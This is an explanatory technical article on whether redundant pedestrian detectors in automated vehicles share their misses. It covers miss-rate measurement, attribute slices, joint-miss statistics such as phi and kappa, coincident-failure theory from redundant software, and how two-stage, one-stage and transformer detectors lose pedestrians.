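# Do different pedestrian detectors miss the same kinds of pedestrians?

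## Pedestrian detectors, attributes and redundant channels

A pedestrian detector is a trained model that locates pedestrians in a camera image or in a scan from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Many automated vehicles carry both sensors so that a detector using one can find pedestrians that a detector using the other misses. The more often the two detectors miss the same pedestrians, the less this helps.

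Suppose a child steps out between two parked cars at dusk, with a car bonnet hiding her legs and hips. In the camera image, her head and jacket make a small dim patch against a dark shopfront. The lidar scan has a few dozen points from her head and shoulders, perhaps fewer. Either detector may miss her, and the vehicle has a reason to brake only if at least one of them detects her. Because she is small, half hidden and badly lit at once, it isn't obvious which of these properties would cause a miss, or whether the same one would make both detectors miss her.

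### From boxes to misses

A camera detector outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many of the boxes have very low scores, so engineers set a confidence threshold and discard the boxes below it. This threshold is the detector's operating point. Lowering it means fewer missed people but more false alarms, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European street scenes. ALFNet missed 7% of these people with no threshold and 61% with a threshold of 0.75. The same change raised Cascade R-CNN's miss rate from 1% to 11%.

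To score a detector, testers need images in which annotators have drawn a box round every pedestrian. They compare the detector's boxes with the annotators' by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap, and testers usually require about 0.5 for a match. Suppose the annotator's box round the child, including her hidden legs, is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 4,000 pixels. If the detector's box is equally wide but covers only her upper 60 pixels, the shared area is 2,400 pixels and the total is still 4,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the boxes match. If the detector's box covered only her top 45 pixels, the IoU would be 0.45 and the test would count her as missed, even though the vehicle would have had a box on her head and chest.

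Matching also has to be one to one. Khoshkdahan and colleagues go through the detections from the highest score to the lowest and pair each with the annotated pedestrian it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. An annotated pedestrian with no matching detection is a miss, or false negative. An unmatched detection is a false alarm, or false positive, including a second box on a pedestrian who already has one. The 45-pixel box therefore produces two errors, a miss and a false alarm. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of annotated pedestrians in the test.

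In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) distinguish false alarms that are badly placed or badly sized boxes on real people from "ghost detections", which have no pedestrian nearby. They regard ghost detections as the ones that disrupt driving.

Feifel and colleagues also object to how benchmarks choose which pedestrians to count. The most common subset, called "reasonable", keeps only people at least 50 pixels tall with at least 65% of the body visible. It would exclude the child between the cars, so missing her would not affect a detector's score. In one scene they show, the rule excludes a pedestrian standing directly in front of the vehicle. To address this, they define a foreground group of clearly visible people taller than about 190 pixels. In their data, people of that height are 22 metres away, roughly the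 distance an automatic emergency brake needs at 30 km/h.

These benchmarks score single images, whereas a vehicle's sensors record a child in many frames per second. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes an object that a sensor identifies in 59 out of 60 frames, and proposes counting the missed frame as a failure only if it could lead to a safety incident. This standard is sensible for a whole vehicle but hard to apply to still images, which most published comparisons use.

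### Camera detectors and lidar detectors

Camera detectors fall into three families. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes for the whole image in a single pass. The YOLO models are the best known, and others include SSD, RetinaNet and FCOS. One-stage detectors tend to be fast, which is why they are popular in vehicles.

A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and refines its bounding box. The R-CNN family works this way, and Faster R-CNN is its usual reference model. Cascade R-CNN repeats the refinement several times.

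A transformer detector starts from a fixed set of learned queries, each of which can produce one box. It decides where the boxes go through attention, which lets every query use information from any part of the image. DETR introduced this design in 2020 and has many successors. Some one-stage and two-stage detectors use a transformer as their backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, but they are not transformer detectors.

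All three families of detector do poorly in low light, despite their different designs. In *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection*, Bouzoulas, Alamikkotervo and Ojala (2025) trained a YOLO model, a Faster R-CNN and a DETR successor on low-light camera images, each with three different sets of labels. The best of the nine models, a DETR successor, found 37% of the pedestrians, and the paper concludes that none of the nine is adequate as a standalone detector. The result does not show whether the three families missed the same pedestrians, and each family has its own stages at which it can lose one.

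Unlike a camera detector, a lidar detector takes in a cloud of points in three dimensions, each with a position and usually the strength of the returning pulse, but no colour. Most lidar detectors sort the points into a grid of small cells, compute features for each cell and predict boxes from those features in one or two stages, much as camera detectors do. The boxes are three-dimensional and include a distance and a heading. Testers match them to annotations either by overlap in three dimensions or by the distance between the two centres on the ground, so the same child can count as found under one rule and missed under the other. Lidar supplies its own light, and Bouzoulas and colleagues note that darkness affects its measurements less than a camera's. If a lidar detector misses the child, the more likely reason is that a small, half-hidden body returns few points.

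### Attributes, slices and profiles

An attribute is a property of a pedestrian, or of the scene around them, that people can name, such as occlusion, height, age, clothing colour or darkness. A slice is all the pedestrians in a test who share an attribute or a combination of attributes, such as children, or children at night. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) score each pedestrian 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and average the scores in a slice to get its error rate. They call a slice weak when its error rate is well above the average for the whole test, which in most of their experiments means at least 1.5 times as high.

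Nameable attributes matter because, as Gannamaneni and colleagues point out, anyone can group all the missed pedestrians together and get an error rate of 100% without learning why they were missed. A group defined by named attributes doesn't depend on the detector's results. For a Faster R-CNN on American driving images, the worst slice listed in their paper held 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated miss rate of 22%, about 16 percentage points above the overall average. An engineer can act on such a finding, for instance by collecting more training images of those pedestrians.

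A detector's attribute profile is the list of its miss rates on each slice. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled pedestrians by age in four sets of driving images. The figures below are short profiles of two detectors from their paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

| Slice | YOLOX (one-stage) | Faster R-CNN (two-stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, day | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| Adults, night | 17.8% | 7.3% |
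| Children, day | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| Children, night | 54.9% | 33.8% |

Faster R-CNN missed fewer people in every slice, but the slices rank in the same order for both detectors. That shared order, rather than how many people each detector missed, reveals their common weak attributes. Li and colleagues labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, so a half-hidden child at dusk would not appear in the table. Where their data include dusk, they count it as day. The table also includes only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, so the rate for children at night in particular depends on few individuals.

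### Redundant channels

A channel is one sensor with its detector, able to report a pedestrian on its own. Vehicles carry redundant channels so that they can still detect pedestrians if one fails. Having several sensors does not guarantee this redundancy. The traditional design, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* describes it, combines camera, radar and lidar into a single channel. Their coverage overlaps, but they are not independent, so mud on the camera lens can degrade the combined result. The alternative is to build channels that could each drive the vehicle alone.

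*Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) makes a similar case for a driverless race car. Combining sensors improves accuracy, but a system that relies on the camera to identify objects and on the lidar to measure depth loses one of these abilities when a sensor fails. The car's designers had the lidar and the camera separately estimate the position and colour of the track markers, so that the car could keep driving if either sensor failed.

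Mud and dead sensors are the easier part of the problem because a vehicle can often detect them. In the example of the child at dusk, both sensors work properly, but the detectors may still miss her.

If a vehicle runs two models on one camera, the second may correct some of the first's errors, such as those caused by a gap in its training data or a poor choice among overlapping boxes. But both models receive the same pixels, so if dusk has removed the contrast between a dark jacket and a shopfront, adding another model can't recover it. A lidar measures distance instead, and the dark jacket may affect it much less. But the lidar and camera view the street from nearly the same place, so a car bonnet that hides a child's legs from one also hides them from the other.

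Other causes can affect every sensor at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a radar keeps measuring when direct sunlight blinds a camera, but it also lists faults for which sensors can't be assumed to fail independently. Frozen or delayed data can corrupt the input before the system combines the sensors' readings, and a calibration error can shift measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears to work normally. The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of redundancy, and *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions that the sensors cover.

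Some experiments support the difference between a second model and a second sensor, but only on toy problems. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and computed the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. The correlation was 0.71 for pairs with the same training data, whether or not their architectures differed. Separate training data lowered it to 0.58. In another experiment, the networks saw three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors. This lowered the correlation more, but not enough for the errors to count as independent. Recognising handwritten characters is very different from detecting pedestrians, and the researchers do not claim that their numbers apply to cameras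 and lidars.

The simplest way for a vehicle to combine its channels is to react whenever at least one reports a pedestrian. Under this rule, the vehicle misses a pedestrian only when every channel does, which with two detectors is a joint miss. However, Gottschalk and colleagues note that false alarms add up as detectors are added, so a designer may prefer to require agreement from two or more.

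### Shared weak attributes and shared misses

Two detectors may be weak on the same attributes, which a comparison of their attribute profiles will show. They may also miss the same individual people, which only a person-by-person record of both detectors on the same scenes will show. A claim that the detectors are redundant depends on whether they miss the same people.

YOLOX and Faster R-CNN both miss children far more often than adults, but their miss rates don't show how often they miss the same children. By day, YOLOX missed about 41 of every 100 children and Faster R-CNN missed 25. A vehicle that ran both detectors and reacted to either would miss only the children that both missed. If YOLOX missed all 25 of the children that Faster R-CNN missed, the vehicle would miss 25, the same as with Faster R-CNN alone. It would miss none if the two groups didn't overlap, and about 10 if the misses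 were independent among these children.

A camera and a lidar could plausibly end up near the favourable end of that range. The camera detector might miss a nearby child in a dark jacket against a dark wall, even though the child returns plenty of laser points. The lidar detector might miss a child much further away who returns only a few points but stands in full view under a street lamp. If this pattern holds across a whole test set, both detectors will have a high miss rate for children but few joint misses. The remaining joint misses will tend to be children who are difficult for both sensors, like the one between the parked cars.

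Earlier research on image classifiers, which name the object in a picture without locating it, distinguished making a similar number of errors from making errors on the same inputs. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) found that convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time, agreed with one another on which pictures were hard more closely than people did. Between networks and people, agreement on line drawings was close to chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) states that how often a model errs and which items it fails on can vary independently.

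Two detectors can miss the same people even when the labelled attributes show no shared weakness. For example, if both tend to miss pedestrians behind the glass of a bus shelter, and nobody has labelled bus shelters, each detector's miss rate may look similar across the labelled attributes even though the two miss almost all the same people.

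## Measuring whether two detectors share their misses

A tester can compute every measure of overlap from one table. Each row describes one annotated pedestrian, with columns for the person's attributes and a column for each detector that records a miss as 1 and a detection as 0.

An invented test with 10,000 pedestrians, 1,000 of them occluded, helps show how the measures differ. Detector A misses 40% of the occluded pedestrians and 4% of the rest, which makes 400 + 360 = 760 misses, or 7.6% overall. Detector B has the same miss rates. Detector C also misses 760 pedestrians, but 40 of them are occluded (4% of that group) and 720 are not (8%).

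### Comparing attribute profiles

The simplest measure is the miss rate in each slice, but it doesn't show that the attribute causes the misses. If most of the occluded people in the test are also far away, distance may explain more of A's 40% miss rate than occlusion does. The measure also depends on correct labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who label attributes automatically with a model trained on images and text, point out that when some labels are wrong, the measured rate mixes the rates for people who have the attribute and people who don't. If a fifth of the people labelled as occluded are really in full view, A's measured miss rate for the slice drops from 40% to about 33%. That calculation assumes that labelling errors are independent of the detector's errors, but the experiments by Gannamaneni and colleagues indicate that this isn't always true.

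A tester can also subtract the detector's average miss rate from its miss rate for each slice. For occluded people, A's gap is about 32 percentage points. This makes it easier to compare a good detector with a poor one, but the same gap can represent different relative weaknesses. A detector that misses 62% of occluded people and 30% of everyone has the same gap as A, but its miss rate for occluded people is only twice its average, while A's is five times. The average also depends on who is in the test. If 70% of the pedestrians were occluded, A's average would be 29% without any change to the detector, and occlusion would no longer count as a weak slice under the rule that requires at least 1.5 times the average error.

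A tester can compare two whole profiles by ranking the slices from best to worst for each detector and computing Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. For the four slices that Li and colleagues measured, adults and children by day and night, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN have a rank correlation of 1. This is weak evidence, because two random orders of four slices would match one time in 24. Rank correlation also does not reflect the size of the differences, so a detector whose miss rates run from 5.0% to 5.3% can have a rank correlation of 1 with one whose rates run from 5% to 60%.

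In the invented test, A and B have a rank correlation of 1, while A and C have −1. But A and B could still share anywhere from 0 to 760 misses. The profiles of A and C narrow the range more, to at most 400 shared misses, because C misses only 40 occluded people and A misses only 360 unoccluded people.

### Counting joint misses

The joint miss rate is the share of all pedestrians that both detectors miss. Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026), in *Differences in Detection*, offer a tool that counts these shared misses. It matches each detector's output to the same annotations and sorts the annotated objects into four groups: those found by both detectors, only the first, only the second, or neither. They used it to compare two versions of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, with different backbones on a benchmark of everyday objects. The version with the lower overall score still found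 some objects that the higher-scoring one missed.

Their tool also sorts misses by type, such as a box in the wrong place, a box with the wrong class or no suitable box at all. This would separate the child whose box covers only her top 45 pixels from a child neither detector boxed. Both count as joint misses if both detectors fail the matching rule, but the consequences for a vehicle would be very different.

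Suppose a row-by-row comparison finds 174 joint misses for detectors A and B, and 45 for A and C. A vehicle that reacted to either detector in a pair would still miss these people, so the joint miss rate is the most direct measure. But it is a poor measure of dependence. If two detectors each miss 10% of people and their errors are independent, they will both miss 1%. If each misses only 2%, independent errors would give a joint miss rate of 0.04%, so a rate of 1% would mean that half of each detector's misses are shared.

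The way a tester averages also matters. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose a score called coverage for systems that run several detectors. For each image, they divide the number of errors common to all the detectors by the number of objects involved. They then average this over the images and subtract the result from 1. Since no voting rule can recover an object that every detector got wrong, they treat coverage as the best that any combination of the detectors could achieve.

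Coverage can differ from 1 minus the joint miss rate because it weights each image equally and includes false alarms. If both detectors miss the only pedestrian in one image and find all nine in another, the joint miss rate is 10%, but coverage is only 50%. If one detector also adds three false alarms to the first image, the number of objects counted there rises from one to four, and coverage for that image rises from 0 to 75%. For a claim about missed pedestrians, it seems better to pool the annotated people across images and count false alarms separately.

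To account for chance, a tester can divide the number of observed joint misses by the number expected if the two detectors' misses were independent. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *j* is the joint miss rate, all as fractions, independence predicts a joint miss rate of *ab*, so the ratio is *j*/(*ab*). In the invented test, the expected number of joint misses is 0.076 × 0.076 × 10,000, or about 58. The ratio is 3.0 for A and B and 0.78 for A and C. A ratio of 3.0 means that B's miss rate is three times as high among the pedestrians A misses (174 of 760, or 23%) as among all pedestrians (7.6%).

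The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two miss rates. YOLOX missed about 41% of the children by day in Li and colleagues' data, so its ratio with Faster R-CNN can't exceed about 2.5, even if YOLOX missed every child that Faster R-CNN missed. When miss rates are very low, the limit is high but the ratio is unstable. Two detectors that each miss 1% of 10,000 people should share one miss by chance, so three or four extra joint misses, perhaps all of the same person in successive frames, would raise the ratio from 1 to 4 or 5.

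### Error correlation and error consistency

Error correlation, also called phi, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns of 1s and 0s. Gottschalk and colleagues used it for their character-recognition networks. It starts from the covariance, which for such columns is just the observed joint miss rate minus the one that independence predicts, *j* − *ab*. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

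phi = (*j* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

For A and B, the covariance is 0.01744 − 0.00578 = 0.01166 and the denominator is 0.0702, so phi is 0.17. That looks small, given that A and B have three times as many joint misses as chance would produce. For A and C, phi is −0.02.

Phi can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If one detector misses 2% of people and another misses 10%, they can share misses on at most 2% of people, which happens when the worse detector misses everyone the better one misses. The covariance is then 0.02 − 0.002 = 0.018. The denominator is √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.042, so phi is 0.43. The worse detector adds nothing in this case, because it finds nobody the better one missed, even though a reader might take 0.43 for moderate dependence. In general, if *a* is the smaller miss rate and *b* the larger, the highest possible phi is √(*a*(1 − *b*)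 / (*b*(1 − *a*))).

Phi also has a lower limit. Two detectors that each miss 7.6% of people and never miss the same person have a phi of only −0.08. Phi should therefore be reported with its highest and lowest possible values, or at least with the two miss rates, from which a reader can calculate them. Changing either detector's confidence threshold changes those limits.

Image-classification researchers generally use a different statistic, Cohen's kappa, under the name "error consistency". Geirhos and colleagues compute it from agreement. Two systems agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. By chance, two detectors with miss rates *a* and *b* would agree on a share *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the pedestrians. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

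kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal for good detectors, because they agree on all the easy pedestrians. A and B would agree on 86% of the pedestrians by chance and actually agree on 88.3%. A and C agree on 85.7%. A tester who looked only at raw agreement would barely notice that A and B have almost four times as many joint misses as A and C.

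Geirhos and colleagues leave out Pearson correlation because they consider it unsuitable for measuring agreement. For columns of 1s and 0s, however, it is closely related to kappa. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that kappa is a rescaled covariance, twice the covariance divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. When the miss rates are equal, kappa and phi are identical, so kappa for A and B is also 0.17. When the rates differ, kappa is nearer to zero than phi. For the detectors with miss rates of 2% and 10%, it can't exceed 0.31. Geirhos and colleagues give an upper limit of 1 whenever expected agreement is above one half, without accounting for the individual error rates, but only systems with equal rates can reach that limit.

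Later work has mostly applied kappa to classifiers. *LAION-C* (2025) compares vision models with people on distorted pictures and reports kappa values between 0.15 and 0.45. Uses of kappa for detectors are hard to find, and Theodoridis and colleagues don't correct their counts for chance. A tester can still compute kappa over the annotated pedestrians, since each one is either detected or missed. Extending it to false alarms is much harder, because there is no natural count of the places where a detector correctly reported nobody.

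"Consistency" can also mean that a single detector behaves similarly on similar images, as it does in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022). A detector that finds three of four people in every frame but misses a different one each time is inconsistent in this sense, whether or not another detector misses the same people.

### How much of the overlap comes from shared weak attributes

A positive phi means that two detectors share more misses than they would by chance. It doesn't identify the cause, which may be a weakness related to a labelled attribute, such as occlusion, or something that nobody has labelled. The covariance can be split into one part for each kind of cause.

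Divide the test set into slices so that every pedestrian is in exactly one. With several attributes, this means using combinations, such as occluded children at night. Let slice *s* hold a share *wₛ* of the pedestrians, with miss rates *aₛ* and *bₛ* and a joint miss rate *jₛ*. The covariance inside the slice is *cₛ* = *jₛ* − *aₛbₛ*, which is zero if the detectors' misses are independent there. Since *jₛ* = *aₛbₛ* + *cₛ*, averaging over the slices gives the overall joint miss rate:

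*j* = Σ *wₛaₛbₛ* + Σ *wₛcₛ*

Subtracting *ab* from both sides turns the left into the overall covariance. The overall miss rates *a* and *b* are themselves weighted averages of the slice rates, so Σ *wₛaₛbₛ* − *ab* equals Σ *wₛ*(*aₛ* − *a*)(*bₛ* − *b*). The result is the law of total covariance:

covariance = Σ *wₛ*(*aₛ* − *a*)(*bₛ* − *b*) + Σ *wₛcₛ*

The sum with the brackets is the covariance between slices, which is the part contributed by shared attribute weaknesses. Each term multiplies one detector's gap from its own average by the other's, so it is positive when both detectors do worse than usual on a slice or both do better, and negative when one does worse and the other better. The remaining sum is the average covariance within slices.

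For A and B, the occluded slice contributes 0.1 × 0.324 × 0.324 = 0.0105 and the rest contribute 0.9 × (−0.036) × (−0.036) = 0.0012. The total is 0.0117, which is the whole covariance found earlier. Independence within each slice predicts 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 160 joint misses among occluded people and 9,000 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 14 among the others, which together match the 174 joint misses. Among occluded people, B is no more likely to miss someone A missed than someone A detected. The misses are correlated across the whole test only because both detectors do worse on the occluded tenth of it.

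For A and C, the same calculation gives 45 joint misses, 16 among occluded people and 29 among the others. A misses a larger share of occluded people than of others, while C misses a smaller share, so the covariance between slices is negative.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates, occluded | 40% and 40% | 40% and 4% |
| Miss rates, others | 4% and 4% | 4% and 8% |
| Miss rates, overall | 7.6% and 7.6% | 7.6% and 7.6% |
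| Joint misses if independent overall | 58 | 58 |
| Joint misses if independent within each slice | 174 | 45 |
| Covariance between slices | 0.0117 | −0.0013 |
| Phi (equal to kappa here) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Real detectors are unlikely to be independent within slices. If the row-by-row comparison of A and B had found 300 joint misses instead of 174, that would be 242 more than the 58 that independence predicts. Occlusion would account for 117 of the excess and covariance within slices for the other 125. Fixing both detectors' weakness on occluded people would then still leave a good deal of overlap to explain. That overlap might come from bus shelters, or from differences in occlusion within the slice, since a person who is 90% hidden is harder to detect than one who is 30% hidden.

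How much of the covariance is within slices and how much is between them depends on how the slices are defined. Dividing occluded people by how much of them is visible could move some covariance from within slices to between them. Labelling errors tend to do the reverse, because they mix easy and hard people in the same slice. With one pedestrian per slice, all the covariance would be between slices and the attributes would explain nothing. Each slice therefore needs enough people to estimate its miss rates reliably, and a tester should choose the slices before looking at the joint misses.

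A reader can calculate the covariance between slices from just the two attribute profiles and the slice sizes. So if a paper reports both detectors on the same test set, with slices that don't overlap, the reader can estimate how many joint misses the detectors' shared weaknesses alone would produce. The actual number could be lower, because covariance within slices can be negative.

### Why separately built systems fail together

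Research on redundant software used the same arithmetic in the 1980s. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that even when several teams write the same program completely separately, the programs generally will not fail independently, contrary to what engineers had hoped.

They imagine all the programs that developers might write for a task. For each input, they define the proportion of these programs that would fail on it, which later authors call the difficulty function. If two programs are drawn independently from this population, the chance that both fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this chance equals the square of the mean difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Independent failures would give only the square of the mean, so the variance is the excess rate of shared failures,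 which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, and the difference arises because both are tossed under the same condition.

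For pedestrian detectors, each pedestrian is an input, and the population is all the detectors engineers might train. If the difficulty is 0.4 for every occluded person and 0.04 for everyone else, its variance in the invented test is 0.0117, the same as the covariance between slices for A and B. The average difficulty is only 7.6%, but a low average does not make misses independent. Eckhardt and Lee stress that the variation in difficulty, not its general level, measures the departure from independence.

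Shared failures can greatly reduce the benefit of combining programs even if difficult inputs are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, nearly 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Five programs that decide by majority vote would then fail about a hundred times less often than one program. An engineer who assumed that the programs fail independently would have predicted an improvement of more than a hundred thousand times.

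*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment that supports the effect. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had separate developers write 27 versions of a program, then ran them on a million test cases. Simultaneous failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Systems that voted among three versions were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. But some of these systems were less reliable than some single versions, so the average does not reliably predict how a particular combination will perform.

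The argument also applies to hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, uses the example of two identical cooling pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail too. Suppose each pump fails 10% of the time. If one-tenth of conditions stop every pump and the rest stop none, the second pump doesn't help. If each pump has the same 10% chance of failing under all conditions, both fail only 1% of the time. A half-hidden child might be a stressful condition for both a camera and a lidar.

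Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the theory to forced diversity, where developers deliberately build programs by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function. The chance of a joint failure is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance between the difficulty functions. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, as in the small example of A and C, the programs will fail together less often than independent ones.

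Littlewood and colleagues doubt that assuming a negative covariance could be justified in a real application. They mention one experiment that found a negative correlation between two methods, but call it rather contrived, and the correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs was positive. Even with a positive covariance, forced diversity does better on average than two programs built by one method if the average reliabilities are the same, but the theory doesn't give the size of the improvement.

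All these results concern averages over many possible programs, but a vehicle has two particular detectors. Eckhardt and Lee note that two versions from the same population may, by chance, fail on entirely separate inputs. Finding out whether a specific pair shares its misses therefore requires measuring that pair.

In software, the difficulty function is almost impossible to estimate because doing so would take many separately written versions of the same program. Bishop and Strigini's *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* addresses the case in which an assessor knows only part of it. Difficulty is easier to estimate for pedestrian detectors. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on the same street scenes, and the share that miss a given pedestrian is a rough estimate of that person's difficulty. It is rough because eight is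 a small sample and because published detectors often have similar designs or training images, so they are hardly a random sample of what engineers might build.

A pair with negative covariance isn't always the better choice. Suppose detector D misses 20% of the occluded people and 30% of the rest, and its misses are independent of A's within each slice. A and D would share 188 misses, fewer than the 220 expected if their misses were independent overall, and phi would be about −0.03. A and B have a phi of 0.17 but share fewer misses, 174. D's weaknesses complement A's, but D misses so many people that the vehicle would do slightly better pairing A with B.

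## How each camera detector design loses a pedestrian

Before comparing two detectors, a tester can predict from their designs which weaknesses they are likely to share. These predictions help the tester choose which attributes to label, and make the tester less likely to see a false pattern in the miss rates afterwards.

All three families start with a backbone network that turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell summarises a patch of pixels. In the original DETR, the cells are 32 pixels apart. The child between the parked cars, whose full box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, would cover about one cell across and three down, and the car bonnet would hide the lowest cell. Most modern detectors use several maps of different resolutions, called a feature pyramid, so they can look for small people on a finer grid.

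### Two-stage detectors

A two-stage detector lays a dense grid of template boxes, called anchors, over the feature maps, with several sizes and shapes at each position. A region proposal network adjusts each anchor's edges and gives it an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object. Only the highest-scoring boxes, called proposals, go on to the second stage. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 640 by 480 image, for which Faster R-CNN keeps 1,000 proposals. The second stage never examines the child if no adjusted anchor overlaps her enough, or if one does but its objectness score is too low.

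The second stage classifies each proposal and refines its box. The classifier may give the child's proposal a pedestrian score below the confidence threshold, so the detector discards it. Refinement can also make a good box worse. If it shrinks a box on her upper 60 pixels to her upper 45, the IoU with the annotator's box drops from 0.6 to 0.45 and she counts as missed.

### Non-maximum suppression

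Several proposals usually land on the same person, and the standard way to remove the extra boxes is non-maximum suppression (NMS). It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it is above a threshold, typically 0.5, and then repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. NMS uses only the boxes and their scores, so it can't distinguish a second box on one person from a box on somebody else.

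Suppose one adult stands partly behind another, and the detector draws an accurate box around each. Both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one is shifted 10 pixels sideways from the other. They share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.6. The detector gives the person in front a score of 0.9 and the person behind 0.7. NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes the second box because the IoU is above the threshold. A threshold of 0.7 would keep the person behind, but it would also keep a false alarm, such as an extra box shifted 10 pixels sideways from the person in front. *A convnet for non-maximum suppression* (2015) argues that any fixed threshold sacrifices either some real people or some precision.

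If two equal boxes of width *w* are offset horizontally by *d*, their IoU is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). This is above 0.5 when *d* is less than a third of *w*, so two people who appear the same size are at risk when their boxes are that close. People who appear different sizes are at less risk. For boxes of the same proportions, IoU can't exceed the square of the ratio of the smaller height to the larger, so an accurate box on an adult can't suppress one on a child who appears less than 71% as tall, however close together they stand.

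Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *NMS by Representative Region*, measured how many people NMS alone can remove. They assumed a perfect box for each of the 99,481 people annotated in the validation set of CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded pictures from the web. NMS with a threshold of 0.5 kept 90,232 of these boxes, a loss of nearly 10%. A threshold of 0.7 reduced the loss to about 1%, but with a real detector it leaves many more false alarms.

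Huang and colleagues propose comparing only the visible parts of the two bodies. In one example, two people's full boxes have an IoU of 0.63, but the boxes around their visible parts have an IoU of 0.18. Another remedy is to raise the threshold where the crowd is denser. *FeatureNMS* (2020) tested this with the true density at each location and found it slightly worse than ordinary NMS, because the higher threshold lets through more false alarms.

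NMS can also lose a person who stands alone. Suppose the detector puts two boxes on the child, one covering her upper 60 pixels with a score of 0.6 and one covering her upper 45 pixels with a score of 0.8. Their IoU is 0.75, so NMS keeps only the smaller, higher-scoring box, which doesn't match the annotation. The test counts her as missed, even though the larger box would have matched.

### One-stage detectors

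A one-stage detector has no region proposal network and classifies every anchor directly. For a 640 by 480 image, RetinaNet has 163,206 anchors, while Faster R-CNN has 1,000 proposals, so RetinaNet is more likely to have a box on a child. But its classifier must separate a few anchors on people from a great many on road, walls and sky, and a dim pedestrian may score below the threshold.

Some one-stage detectors, such as FCOS, replace anchors with grid points that each predict a box directly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *DETR for Crowd Pedestrian Detection* that the training rule for assigning anchors or points to a person usually picks anchors that overlap the person's box enough, or points close to its centre. When one person stands behind another, the centre of the hidden person's box may lie on the body of the person in front, so the detector has to learn to find the hidden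 person from the other person's features.

Anchors also fit unusual shapes poorly. A crouching adult might have a box 70 pixels wide and 60 tall. An anchor 40 pixels wide and 100 tall with the same centre has an IoU of only 0.41 with that box. If the rule requires 0.5 and no other anchor fits better, the detector learns nothing from this person. The anchors in a two-stage detector's region proposal network have the same limitation. Grid points avoid this problem because they have no preset shape. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, attribute much of the drop in pedestrian detectors' performance on new datasets to design choices, such as anchor settings, that developers tailor to one dataset.

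Most one-stage detectors finish with NMS and can lose people there too. Exceptions include the YOLO model in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), whose title calls it "end-to-end", the usual term for a detector that needs no NMS. A tester should therefore check whether the particular model uses NMS instead of assuming so from its family.

### Transformer detectors

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which has 100 queries that each output either a box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated object with exactly one query, minimizing the total cost of the pairing. The remaining queries learn to output "no object", even if their boxes are on a real person. Because the queries also exchange information through attention, the model can learn to avoid duplicates without NMS.

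To check this, Carion and colleagues applied NMS to the output of each layer. NMS helped after the first layer, where the queries hadn't yet exchanged information, but slightly lowered the score in the last layers by deleting correct boxes. DETR could therefore report both adults whose boxes are 10 pixels apart.

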